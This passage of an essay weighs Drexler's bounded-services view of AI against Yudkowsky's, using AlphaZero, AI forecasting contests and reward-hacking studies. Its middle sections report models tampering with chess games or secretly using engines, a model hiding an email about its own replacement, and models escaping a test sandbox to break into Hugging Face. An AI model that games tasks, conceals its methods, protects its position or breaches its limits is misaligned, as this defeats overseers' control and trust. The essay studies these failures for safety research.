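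Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system, that AlphaGo isn't a general AI, and that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress. He argued that if progress had to be slow and specialised even after somebody discovered how to make AI general, progress before that discovery shouldn't look like AlphaGo's.

Hanson replied that computer science had produced simple, general tools before. Sorting algorithms and linear regression are superhuman at what they do, and people use them in many fields. He accepted AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. But useful software mostly combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and he expected a system as broad as the world economy to need much of that complexity. One more tool was therefore little evidence either way. He had argued in *How Different AGI Software*, a reply to an earlier claim by Yudkowsky about Go, that big jumps from a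 single innovation are rare and that most progress comes from many small ones.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero's result was a good deal more likely if he was right than if Hanson was. If it was twice as likely, for example, someone who started at even odds should move to two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. Hanson thought the result was about equally likely on both views, which gives no reason to move. Neither had published a forecast of AlphaGo Zero that would settle this, so readers had to judge afterwards what each theory would have predicted, and it is easy to bias that judgement towards one's own view.

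A commenter on Hanson's reply proposed a better test, saying they would lean strongly towards Yudkowsky if AI systems kept getting more capable over many years without getting more complicated. Something like this has happened with language models, and Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks much too long. Hanson did better in doubting that a single project would leave the others behind, as none has, and several companies have built models of similar strength.

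The size of the jump in Go was also in dispute. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano told Yudkowsky that he still seemed to be overestimating it. Christiano asked him to picture a graph of chess engines' strength over time and consider whether the arrival of neural networks would show up as a noticeable jump.

If Yudkowsky read AlphaGo Zero correctly, planners that understand the outside world would arrive sooner and with less warning. They might still stick to their tasks, so this is not direct evidence about whether a bounded task keeps a planner safe.

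### Is there as much room above humans elsewhere?

AlphaZero may also be unusual because games leave so much room above human skill. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that this gives people misleading intuitions about superintelligence. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess, and he distinguishes three limits on what people can do. Chess players are limited by computation, since nobody can examine enough positions, and a faster machine can overcome that limit. In writing, the limits are intrinsic to the task. In medical research, people are limited by a lack of knowledge that has to come from experiments.

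Forecasting shows how a task can have a ceiling. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and nobody can find out more in advance. The Brier score, a standard measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70% and averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Someone who says 60% averages 0.22, which is already close to the best average that any forecaster, however intelligent, can achieve.

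If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the open-world claim is less frightening, because a planner with bad subgoals would have less of an advantage over the people trying to stop it. But Drexler would also have less to hope for, because there would be fewer superhuman services to buy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, considers these predictions already false or soon to be, and suggests that the essay's argument may prove wrong, as earlier doubts about chess computers did.

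AI has improved quickly at forecasting. The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and AI systems forecast the same real events. Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 contest and an AI came third. By 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Only a year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because the models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. In September *Stižu superprognostičari* (Jutarnji list, 2026), a Croatian version of an article from *The Economist*, reported that AI had beaten people at forecasting.

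A comparison between teams came out closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, matched ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten beat every individual bot. But in the second quarter of 2025 the professionals' lead was about 20 points, so the bots caught up in roughly a year.

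Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes a separate finding of parity, from the ForecastBench benchmark. Some of ForecastBench's questions about "real-world events" were really about statistics, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment argues that these are a poor substitute for questions about new geopolitical situations with little data. The complaint is reasonable, and it matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about geopolitics. But Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer.

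The prediction has therefore not clearly failed for teams, but the part about trained individuals now looks doubtful. A tie doesn't show how much room is left above the best humans, because machines would reach a tie whether or not they were about to level off. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* sets out both possibilities and cites a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3–6% on sports results and box office takings. That suggests a low ceiling for those questions. Elections and wars may be different, since someone who understood the people involved much better might be able to predict a lot more.

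## What happens when a general-purpose model is told to win a game

Large language models are fairly close to the kind of system that could test the bounded-task claim against the open-world claim. They have learned about chess, computers and cheating from the same body of text, and developers often let them run commands on a computer. In 2025 and 2026, several groups told such models to win a game and recorded how they tried to do so.

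### Game agents that exploited a fault

Narrow programs had been winning games in unintended ways for years before that. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

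Two years after the boat exploited its game's scoring, researchers at the University of Freiburg found an agent exploiting a bug in the game itself. They were training networks on Atari games, including *Q\*bert*, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. One agent finished the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random until, for reasons the researchers didn't know, the cubes started to flash and the score climbed to nearly a million.

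That agent only used moves that a human player could make, and its training included no information about what a bug was. So narrow training doesn't rule out specification gaming if a program's ordinary actions can trigger a bug. If AlphaZero's simulator had wrongly scored stalemate as a win for the side that forced it, AlphaZero would probably have discovered this through self-play and become superhuman at forcing stalemates.

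Both agents found a fault by accident, since neither could look for one on purpose, and training reinforced whatever had raised the score. A language model, by contrast, can read a game's code and think of interfering with it the first time it plays.

### The Palisade experiment

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, ran the best-known test of this in early 2025. Its researchers Alexander Bondarenko, Denis Volk, Dmitrii Volkov and Jeffrey Ladish gave each model a computer it could operate by typing commands. They told the model to win against a powerful chess engine, gave it a command for submitting moves, and suggested that it take a look around. The engine was Stockfish, which none of the models could beat in a fair game. Fortune (2025) reported that the models always played black.

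The game's files were on that computer, where the model could access them. Some models left the files alone and lost. Others interfered with the game or used a chess engine to choose their moves, and the researchers counted both successful and failed attempts.

They revised their paper in August 2025. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the revised figures for o3 and o1-preview, two OpenAI reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they act. The figure for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, comes from the first version of the paper, as reported in López's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*.

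| Model | Behaviour under the standard prompt |
|---|---|
| o3 | went outside the game in 88% of runs, and never won by ordinary play |
| o1-preview | tried to in 36% of 123 runs |
| DeepSeek R1 | tried to in 11% of runs |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | tried to in some runs |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost never tried |
| o1 and o3-mini | never tried, but their runs failed for technical reasons unusually often |

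The attempts often failed. In the first version of the study, o1-preview tried in 37% of its games and won only 6%. Klein noticed in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, a report for Chess.com, that one position the models substituted for the real one was only a draw, because White could take the black queen.

The study's judges disagreed about up to a quarter of the runs, so a rate like R1's 11% is uncertain. The gap between o3 and the models that almost never tried is too large to be explained by this disagreement.

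The models also wrote notes as they played, and Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "chess"* quotes some that o1-preview wrote in a losing position. The model wrote that it would change its approach completely, and that its task was to win against the engine, not necessarily to win fairly. This closely matches what Yudkowsky's account of real-world chess would predict. The goal was still to win one game of chess, but the model considered ways to win other than by playing chess moves.

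When the prompt described Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion", GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never interfering to interfering more than two-thirds of the time, according to Klein.

### Whether this counts as cheating

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, thought the study wildly anthropomorphised the models. In his view, the models had a task and solved it with the moves available to them. López agreed, and added that breaking the rules of chess would be a real alignment problem if the researchers had told the models to follow them.

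Other critics made the point with a thought experiment in which a kidnapper locks someone in a room whose electronic lock opens only when a chess engine loses. The prisoner edits the game file and walks out. Nobody would conclude that the prisoner cheats at chess. Editing the file in a tournament is cheating because everyone there takes the result as a measure of skill, and Palisade didn't state in its prompt that anyone was measuring skill.

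Palisade's side answered that the rules of chess are well known, that the models know them, and that most models left the game alone under the standard prompt. This reply is reasonable but limited. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet interfered when the prompt praised the engine, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why they held back under the standard one. But the praise may also have made the task look more like a puzzle with a trick to it.

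The critics are probably right that "cheating" is too strong a word for much of this, but their argument doesn't help the bounded-task claim. If "win" naturally includes interfering with the game, even a goal as small as winning one game of chess permits means that have nothing to do with chess. David Joerg of Chess.com told Klein that AI isn't malicious, just "extremely literal", and that people need to spell out the rules. If a developer has to list every forbidden method, keeping the task small gives little protection.

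### Giving the model a legitimate way to win

The models had no realistic chance of beating Stockfish fairly, so perhaps they interfered only because they had no other way to do what they were told. Gerson and Aditya tested this in a project for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They adapted Palisade's setup for GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, using chess and a larger version of tic-tac-toe.

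In the tic-tac-toe version, the model first plays a practice game and learns that its opponent is too strong. In the official game, a win earns 10 points and a draw or loss subtracts 1. The model can ask for a hint giving the best move at any time, for a fee. Gerson and Aditya ran 20 games at each fee and recorded whether the model first asked for a hint or tried to cheat.

When a hint deducted only a few points, all three models took hints more often and cheated less. Cheating rose roughly linearly as the deduction grew. At a deduction of 11 points, a win with one hint earns 10 − 11 = −1, the same as losing, and the models almost never took one. Gemini 3 Pro cheated most readily and GPT-5 least. Smaller models behaved less sensibly, and often took a hint even when winning with it would score no better than losing.

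A system that aimed only to maximize points, and was sure that cheating would work, would never give up points for a hint, because cheating carries no point penalty. So something held these models back, which may have been a reluctance to cheat or doubt that cheating would succeed. If a model estimates that cheating works 70% of the time and otherwise leads to a loss, the attempt is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7 points on average, and taking a single hint is better if it deducts less than 3.3 points. Gerson and Aditya don't claim to have determined which explanation is right.

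Their results partly answer the objection about hopeless opponents. The models still cheated in some games when they had a legitimate way to win, though much less often when that way took little effort.

### Newer models and a small change of wording

Goodhart Labs, a group that tests models for this kind of behaviour, built a later version of the chess test. The model is told that the test is meant to evaluate its chess ability and that only a win scores. A chess engine is available on the same computer, and the instructions don't forbid using it. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, used the engine in 18 of 20 games, according to echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*.

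Hoang (2026) repeated the test in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, and Astra used the engine in all 20 games. It won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final reports. Hoang wondered whether a model trained to use tools might reasonably count those tools as part of its ability. Two clarifications, neither of which mentioned engines, greatly reduced the engine use. When a linked note defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, Astra played five games without the engine and lost them all. When the prompt said "your own reasoning" instead of "your ability", it used the engine in one game out of ten.

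Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt, then took the final figures from fresh games with the best ones, which reduces the risk that those prompts only looked good by chance. The figures suggest that Astra mostly kept to the limit once the prompt made it clear.

A commenter replied that Hoang could try every phrasing and keep whichever one worked, whereas someone with a real task has to know in advance that the AI will do what they meant, which means finding the loopholes before the AI does. This test had one obvious loophole, and closing it still required rewording the instructions.

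In its pilot, the consultant's site echohive ran nearly the same task with different software around the model. The model used an engine in only 3 of 10 games, and in one of those it announced that it would use Stockfish. With a 95-word opening that appealed to honesty and integrity, it used one in 0 of 10. That difference could easily be luck, because even if the appeal had no effect, all three cases would fall in the first group about one time in ten.

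On a wider range of work, some newer models rarely cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In results from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, but Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

A model may take fewer forbidden shortcuts in a test than in ordinary use, because it may recognise the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often took a forbidden or unintended shortcut. Adding one line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, reduced the rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these findings very tentative, but they make it harder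 to trust a low rate measured in a test.

### What training contributes

Drexler expects practice on many bounded tasks to produce skill without broader ambitions. The nearest evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which compares four pairs of models. In each pair, developers made the second model by giving the first further reinforcement learning, largely on bounded tasks, namely maths and coding problems with answers that a program could check.

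The researchers then put the models in eight new situations where they could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a salesperson's assistant can meet its quota by recording an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one of them recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. The researchers measured how much more often a model hid that message than a similar one about replacing a different product.

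Averaged over the eight situations, the further training raised the rate of gaming in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that gamed 10% of its tasks before would game about 13% to 27% afterwards. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other kinds.

Greater ability explains some of this, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to game it. Still, the result counts against the hope that training on bounded tasks will by itself produce a system that sticks to the intended means. A habit of meeting the stated target by any available route can spread from task to task without the system having any goal that outlasts them, so the result isn't evidence of the life goals that Drexler doubted would appear. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of its environment reduced the gaming substantially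 but didn't eliminate it.

### From the chessboard to another company's computers

A much more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. It had deliberately left its usual safeguards off to see what the models could do. By Ward's account, the models escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. There they opened five customers' datasets whose names suggested they held answers to the benchmarks. Hugging Face believes the models were trying to cheat on the test, but it isn't certain.

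Girish Gupta of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that ExploitGym's public prompts seem to restrict both targets and methods. So unless OpenAI had radically changed the task, the break-in wasn't a case of following instructions too literally. This is close to what López said would be a real alignment problem.

Together, these cases make it hard to argue that a bounded goal is enough to keep a capable system's behaviour within bounds. The test and every chess game had a definite end. Gaining resources was useful even within a single game, because the model could get a second chess engine in seconds.

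But the chess models interfered only with the game they were playing. They didn't save anything for the next game, copy themselves elsewhere or try to stop anyone from switching them off. The break-in at Hugging Face went much further, but its most likely explanation is also narrow. Neither case is evidence of a lasting goal or a general search for power.

### Drexler's reply and how to test it

Drexler could fairly answer that none of these systems is the kind of service he described. Their developers trained them on a very broad range of material, didn't optimise them for chess, and didn't penalise them for actions other than moves. Palisade then gave them access to the game's files. A chess service of that kind would receive a position and return a move, while separate code would hold the board, which the service couldn't alter. It would also be good at chess, so it would have less reason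 to look for another way to win.

This reply is right for chess, as AlphaZero proves. Restricting access is harder when the job requires a computer. OpenAI's models got out of a restricted environment. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its models had breached real organisations. According to Ward, a configuration mistake had left test machines connected to the internet when Anthropic thought they were offline. These incidents were rare, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months.

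The part of the reply about training remains untested, since none of these studies used a model trained in the way Drexler recommends. An experiment could vary the goal, the training and the access separately:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | win this game | win as many games as possible this month |
| Training | a general language model | the same model, trained further on chess with a charge for every action except a move |
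| Access | can only submit moves | can also reach the game's files and other programs |

That gives eight combinations. If Drexler is right about training, the specialised model should leave the files alone even when it can reach them and is losing. If he is right about goals, the models with a month to play should try more often to get things that will be useful later, such as extra computing time.

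The size of the penalty would matter a great deal. Drexler argued that a penalty removes abilities that don't help with the task, but interfering with the game does help if the model can change the record that determines its score. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and interference raises the chance of winning from 5% to 90%. Training would then favour interference unless the penalty for it was above 0.85 points. Developers could instead take the score from a copy of the game that the model can't reach, which would be worth testing separately.

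The opponent should be one that the model beats about half the time. The prompt should state the rules plainly and give no hint that anyone is studying the model's behaviour. Ten games per condition would be too few, because an 80% chance of telling a 10% rate of interference from a 30% rate requires about 60. The researchers should also ask the specialised model to interfere with a game. If it can't, the training has removed the ability, as Drexler predicts. If it can, a different prompt or a harder opponent might bring out the behaviour.

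## Whether bounded services can do the most valuable work

A chess service that passed all those tests would help Drexler's case, but people need new medicines, better machines and well-run companies more than they need a better chess player. His case extends to this more valuable work only if people can combine services into something about as capable as a general agent and can keep the most valuable tasks bounded.

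### Why Drexler sees little reason to build a general agent

One chapter of Drexler's report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". By an AGI agent he means a single system that has all the abilities, modifies itself and pursues goals in the world. He answers two arguments that somebody will inevitably build one. The first is that AI able to improve itself will almost unavoidably become such an agent. He replies that improving AI is ordinary research and development, which many separate tools can speed up without any of them rewriting itself. The second is that a general agent would be too useful to pass up. He replies that customers pay for particular results, such as a spacecraft design or good care for a patient, and that no single job needs every ability.

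A fixed list of services would not cover every task. Drexler answers that creating a new service is itself a task that a service can do, either by training a new system or by combining existing ones. The collection can then handle any task, even though no single service can handle them all. He says "comprehensive" in CAIS means effectively the same as "general" in AGI, so anyone who thinks an agent could do more must doubt that the collection would work.

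He also sketches how the collection could send each task to the right service. Neural networks already represent pictures, sentences and products as vectors, which are lists of numbers, with similar things placed close together. A system could represent tasks and services the same way, then choose the service whose vector is closest in direction to the task's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of matching entries.

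In a toy version, two numbers describe each task and service, one for language and one for vision. Translating a photographed street sign might be (0.6, 0.8), a text translator (1, 0), an image recogniser (0, 1) and a photo translator (0.71, 0.71). The services' similarities to the task are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99, so the system assigns it to the photo translator. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, and Drexler cites a method that finds 100 close matches among more than 10 million vectors in milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a slower, more resource-intensive service that trains new ones.

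Drexler's model for this is the division of labour in a company. Organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and salespeople learn their jobs separately, and the managers who coordinate them need only a little of what each one knows. Separate training also lets an ability develop where examples of it are common. A self-driving car trained only on roads would rarely have seen a child chasing a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so Drexler would give it a model of human behaviour learned elsewhere.

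Separate services can also check each other's work. Suppose a project has 20 steps and the services get each step right 95% of the time. They get all 20 right only about 36% of the time. If an independent checker catches four in five of the errors, and a second attempt fixes those, each step is right 99% of the time and the whole project about 82% of the time. So checking can make a long chain of services much more reliable, but only where a checker can spot the errors.

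### What gets lost between services

The AI researcher Richard Ngo talked with Drexler several times over a few months and came away sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argued that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's example of a task that doesn't split up was writing his own comments on Drexler's ideas. As he wrote, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of those ideas, which he kept revising, and draw on a lot of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

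This objection allows for AI built out of parts. Ngo doubted that people could specify those parts, or even understand them, without making the whole much less competitive. Networks trained as a whole were already beating systems with human-designed parts, and he thought this was because people don't know how best to divide up thinking. Drexler's argument depends on each service having a known task. If any part that does useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would count too, and that wouldn't make the brain safe.

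Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many services need the same abilities, it may be cheaper to build one system that has them all, especially if it can learn new tasks quickly without retraining.

Something has to combine the services on a job that nobody has done before, and Ngo called this an overseer. It would probably need broad knowledge of the world, superhuman planning and a lot of time to carry out each plan, so he was much less sure that developers could keep it bounded. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case their disagreement was about how well such an overseer would compete. AlphaZero provides no evidence on this question, because it only ever has one job and nothing to delegate.

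Competition might also lead companies to remove the people who run them. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep them. It could connect its AI systems and give them a goal such as maximising shareholder value. This resembles Gwern's economic argument against tool AI, applied to a whole company. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this scenario was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

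Ngo accepted more of the model than this suggests. He was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general system. For example, an AI might learn to imitate lawyers by studying court documents, without understanding the law as they do. He also thought services were significantly less likely than agents to cause a catastrophe.

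He still wanted technical researchers to concentrate on agents, partly because a bigger risk leaves more to reduce. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, more than the 4.5 removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths. He was less confident about this than about his other claims.

### Shared designs, shared networks and shared goals

Drexler wrote that it would be surprising if any single network architecture (the layout of a network before training) turned out to be optimal for proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. The transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017, now underlies nearly all large language models and many image systems. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, uses it for chess. One architecture therefore does very well at very different tasks, but Drexler's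 forecast, as worded, isn't clearly wrong, because nobody has shown that the transformer is the best possible architecture for each task.

Systems that share an architecture can still be separate. AlphaZero, for example, used separate copies for chess, shogi and Go. Language models are more unified, because one set of weights does many jobs, but a company can still run a thousand copies of a model on a thousand unrelated jobs. Drexler was mostly wrong to expect separate services to have separate weights, but his safety argument depends much more on whether the copies together form a system with one lasting goal.

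*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written a little over four years after the report, explains Drexler's mistake in terms of cost. It says he missed foundation models, which developers train once on very general data and then adapt to particular tasks. The essay imagines that training a system from scratch costs $1 trillion for each task, so a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all hundred cost only about $1.1 trillion.

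If the real figures are anything like these, automation could come quite suddenly, whereas Drexler's readers may have pictured it spreading from one task to the next. A few companies would supply the models that everyone else adapts. A fault in one of those models could then appear in services throughout the economy, although a few developers might also be easier to control than thousands. The essay still predicts some specialisation, because a small translation model is cheaper to run than one that could manage a company.

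The checks that Drexler relied on are weaker when the worker and the checker come from the same model, because they may make the same mistakes. If the checker in the 20-step project catches only one error in five, each step is right 96% of the time and the whole project is right about 44% of the time, only slightly better than the 36% with no checker.

Drexler revisited the report in 2023. He thought its general model still fitted quite well, though language models were far from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but now saw that a single general technology could provide many of them. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt a broad model to a focused role with further training or even a prompt.

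He also conceded that language models significantly weakened his argument that packing every ability into one system would be needlessly complicated, though he didn't think they defeated it. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably develop them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable organisation of task-focused parts.

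This is a significant concession. In 2019, Drexler could hope that bounded services would have a technical advantage because general systems would be harder to build. If a general model can serve equally well as the basis for a translator or an agent with ambitious goals, much more depends on which one people choose to build.

In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Jack Clark still credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as many improving services rather than one inscrutable, independent agent. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such services. Drexler seems to have been right about what people met first, but his prediction leaves open whether the services will stay separate. Many of them are now agents, which his model allows.

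### A design service, stage by stage

Drexler's most detailed example of a bounded service doing ambitious work is engineering design. He picked it because it resembles the standard description of a dangerous oracle. A good design system needs broad knowledge of the world and has to make plans and communicate with people.

Suppose a town wants a cheap pump for its wells. Drexler's service would go through roughly these stages:

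1. One part talks to the townspeople, asks questions and looks at their sketches, and writes an informal description of what they want.
2. Another part turns this into technical specifications, such as a flow rate, a maximum cost and a list of available materials.
3. The core of the service generates candidate pumps, simulates them, scores them against the specifications and tries again.
4. A shared library stores the useful designs so that later projects can start from them.
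5. People and other AI systems screen the best candidates and compare them with rival designs, and the town decides what to build. Experience with the finished pumps helps to improve the next ones.

None of these parts is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. The core searches hard, much as AlphaZero does, but only through pump designs in a simulator. Drexler adds that human engineers already organise their work in much the same way. A general agent that designed pumps would have to do similar things internally, where they would be harder to inspect.

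He also doesn't think human oversight would slow the service down much, because finding out what people want is part of designing anything. With the model of human approval that he proposes for planning systems, the service could also remind customers of things they forgot to ask for.

Drexler takes a similar approach to medical research. Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, build laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler would divide the research among many systems with different tasks, under human oversight, so nobody would need to give one agent the whole goal.

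I think the simulator is the important part of the pump example because it gives the core a closed world, as chess does for AlphaZero.

The simulator will leave things out, though. If it doesn't model sand, the search may favour pumps that jam as soon as sand gets in, because jamming doesn't lower their score. The engineers would discover this with the first test pump and correct the simulator. That works when a failed test ruins only one pump. If the first trial of a design could kill a lot of people, the reviewers have to understand the design before anyone builds it.

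### Work that is dangerous however a system does it

In late 2021, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a series of written conversations that centered on this problem. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts with games. People once considered chess the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the algorithm that mastered it was essentially useless for real-world tasks. The same happened with Go, StarCraft and protein folding. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of science.

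Ngo's inference from games to the rest of the economy is probably the most explicit that either side has made. Theorem-proving and much of programming have since gone roughly as he expected, but the systems that do them are far more general than AlphaZero. The pattern he saw in games was therefore a better guide to what AI would be able to do than to how narrow it would be.

Yudkowsky objected to the forecast less than Ngo expected. He said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, before the world ends. He was less comfortable with an AI designing nanomachinery that protein-based factories could build. He called these different orders of problem, and said that only the nanomachinery offered a path to "pivotal impact".

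Yudkowsky means enough impact to stop other people from destroying the world with AI. He thinks somebody careless will eventually build a system that could do that, and that a safe AI is therefore not much use unless it helps to prevent it. This standard for valuable work is so demanding that a service could cure several diseases and still not meet it.

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is one candidate for such work. Ngo suggested that if limited AI systems could do it better than humans, people might use them to make more powerful systems safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised this suggestion for a newsletter and sent Yudkowsky the draft. Yudkowsky replied by email that such systems would be dangerous because of the "lethally powerful work" they were doing, not because of any particular way of doing it. He compared asking for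 a safely weak system that could do world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water".

Shah's summary gives the reasoning behind this. A plan with a very large effect has to work in a complicated world, so whatever produces it must forecast consequences, anticipate obstacles and search for ways around them. Developers select systems for their ability to produce such plans, but this selection doesn't determine what goals the plans serve. Alignment research seems a particularly bad case, because a system that understands how an AI might escape human control could use that knowledge itself.

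Yudkowsky also accused optimists of switching examples mid-argument. He said they picture their helpful AI handing over complete recipes for protein factories when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem when asked how safe it is. Drexler's design service is open to the same charge. Engineers can meaningfully approve a pump design because they can check it, but no human could check every instruction for a machine that puts trillions of atoms in place.

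Drexler could answer that AI reviewers would help with the checking. They might, but the safety of the whole service would then depend on the reviewers, which would have to understand the machine about as well as the designer does.

### Ngo's and Shah's answers

Ngo had four kinds of system in mind: limited AI used for tasks such as alignment research, general AI that states plans without carrying them out, planners with constraints on how they reason, and planners whose main aim is to produce plans with certain properties, such as deference to the user, and not just plans that lead to a certain outcome.

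He objected when Shah's draft called the limited systems "narrow". He meant any system without the intelligence and agency needed to destroy the world, which could include systems with a lot of general ability. Humans have general intelligence, and he didn't think every system with general intelligence could destroy the world. He also rejected the idea that limited systems could save the world but not destroy it, since plenty of people would be willing to use them destructively.

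Yudkowsky didn't think it would help much to have people carry out the AI's plans. He argued that plans powerful enough to save the world in human hands would also be dangerous there, and that an AI whose plans were too weak for that would be useless. When Ngo mentioned AI that only answers questions, Yudkowsky asked which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without requiring a dangerously general system to answer them.

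But Yudkowsky didn't dismiss bounded tasks altogether. When Ngo described a way of training AI with bounded tasks and human feedback, Yudkowsky said he would agree with one interpretation of it, but that its safety came entirely from the tasks being bounded. Ngo thought most of the danger came from systems trained by reward on open-ended goals, and he expected those to take much longer because long real-world projects give feedback so slowly. Both men thought bounded tasks were safer, but they disagreed about how much people could get done with them.

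Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful planning is frightening and that developers will build systems that do it, but he was more optimistic for three reasons. First, partial safeguards might not solve the problem, but they could raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. For example, a system that only displays its plans can't cause extinction until those plans are complicated enough that the people following them don't notice where they lead. Second, he thought a planner might well end up with a good enough goal without much effort from its developers. Third, he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects.

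An invented capability scale illustrates his point about safeguards. Suppose an AI needs a level of 60 to do alignment research better than any human, and an AI without safeguards becomes catastrophic at 50. If safeguards raise the catastrophic level to 70, developers can use systems between 60 and 70 to do the research. If they raise it only to 55, there is no usable range. Yudkowsky in effect expects no usable range, because he thinks the ability to do the research is the dangerous ability. Shah thought there was a real chance of one.

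Shah called this a major crux and wished that Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more time on it. He expected AI to progress through rules of thumb that gradually become less shallow, while he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change from a collection of such rules to real planning. Soares had identified nearly the same crux during an earlier conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, when he asked whether "non-scary cognition" could end the period of greatest risk, or would at least last long enough for people to learn how to align what came next.

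In that conversation Yudkowsky said that AlphaZero and the rest of the deep learning revolution had shifted his views a lot. He had concentrated on AI that gains ability by rewriting itself and hadn't considered how far developers could get by using 10,000 chips on a problem. He didn't regard this as evidence against his views on planning, which he considered a separate and simpler matter.

### Is today's planning still like AlphaZero's?

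A later forum discussion considered Yudkowsky's burning-house example, in which an AI's report leaves out the loss of a music collection. One participant thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already knew enough about what people value to help with such cases. The participant added that the superhuman planning algorithms of the time were either simple ones that humans had written, as in AlphaZero, or mostly distilled from such algorithms. The participant thought this distillation would not make it harder to get a system to explain itself in ordinary language.

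AlphaZero fits both descriptions, since its network learned to match a search that its designers wrote. If all superhuman planning worked this way, Drexler's position would be strong, because people would write the planner and could decide what it searched through.

Another participant accepted the point about the music collection but not the wider conclusion. This participant thought a system could understand that people like music without understanding consequences well enough to automate programming or engineering, and would have been surprised if language models had improved smoothly until they could program something as complex as Twitter on their own. Language models have since come much closer to that than the participant expected.

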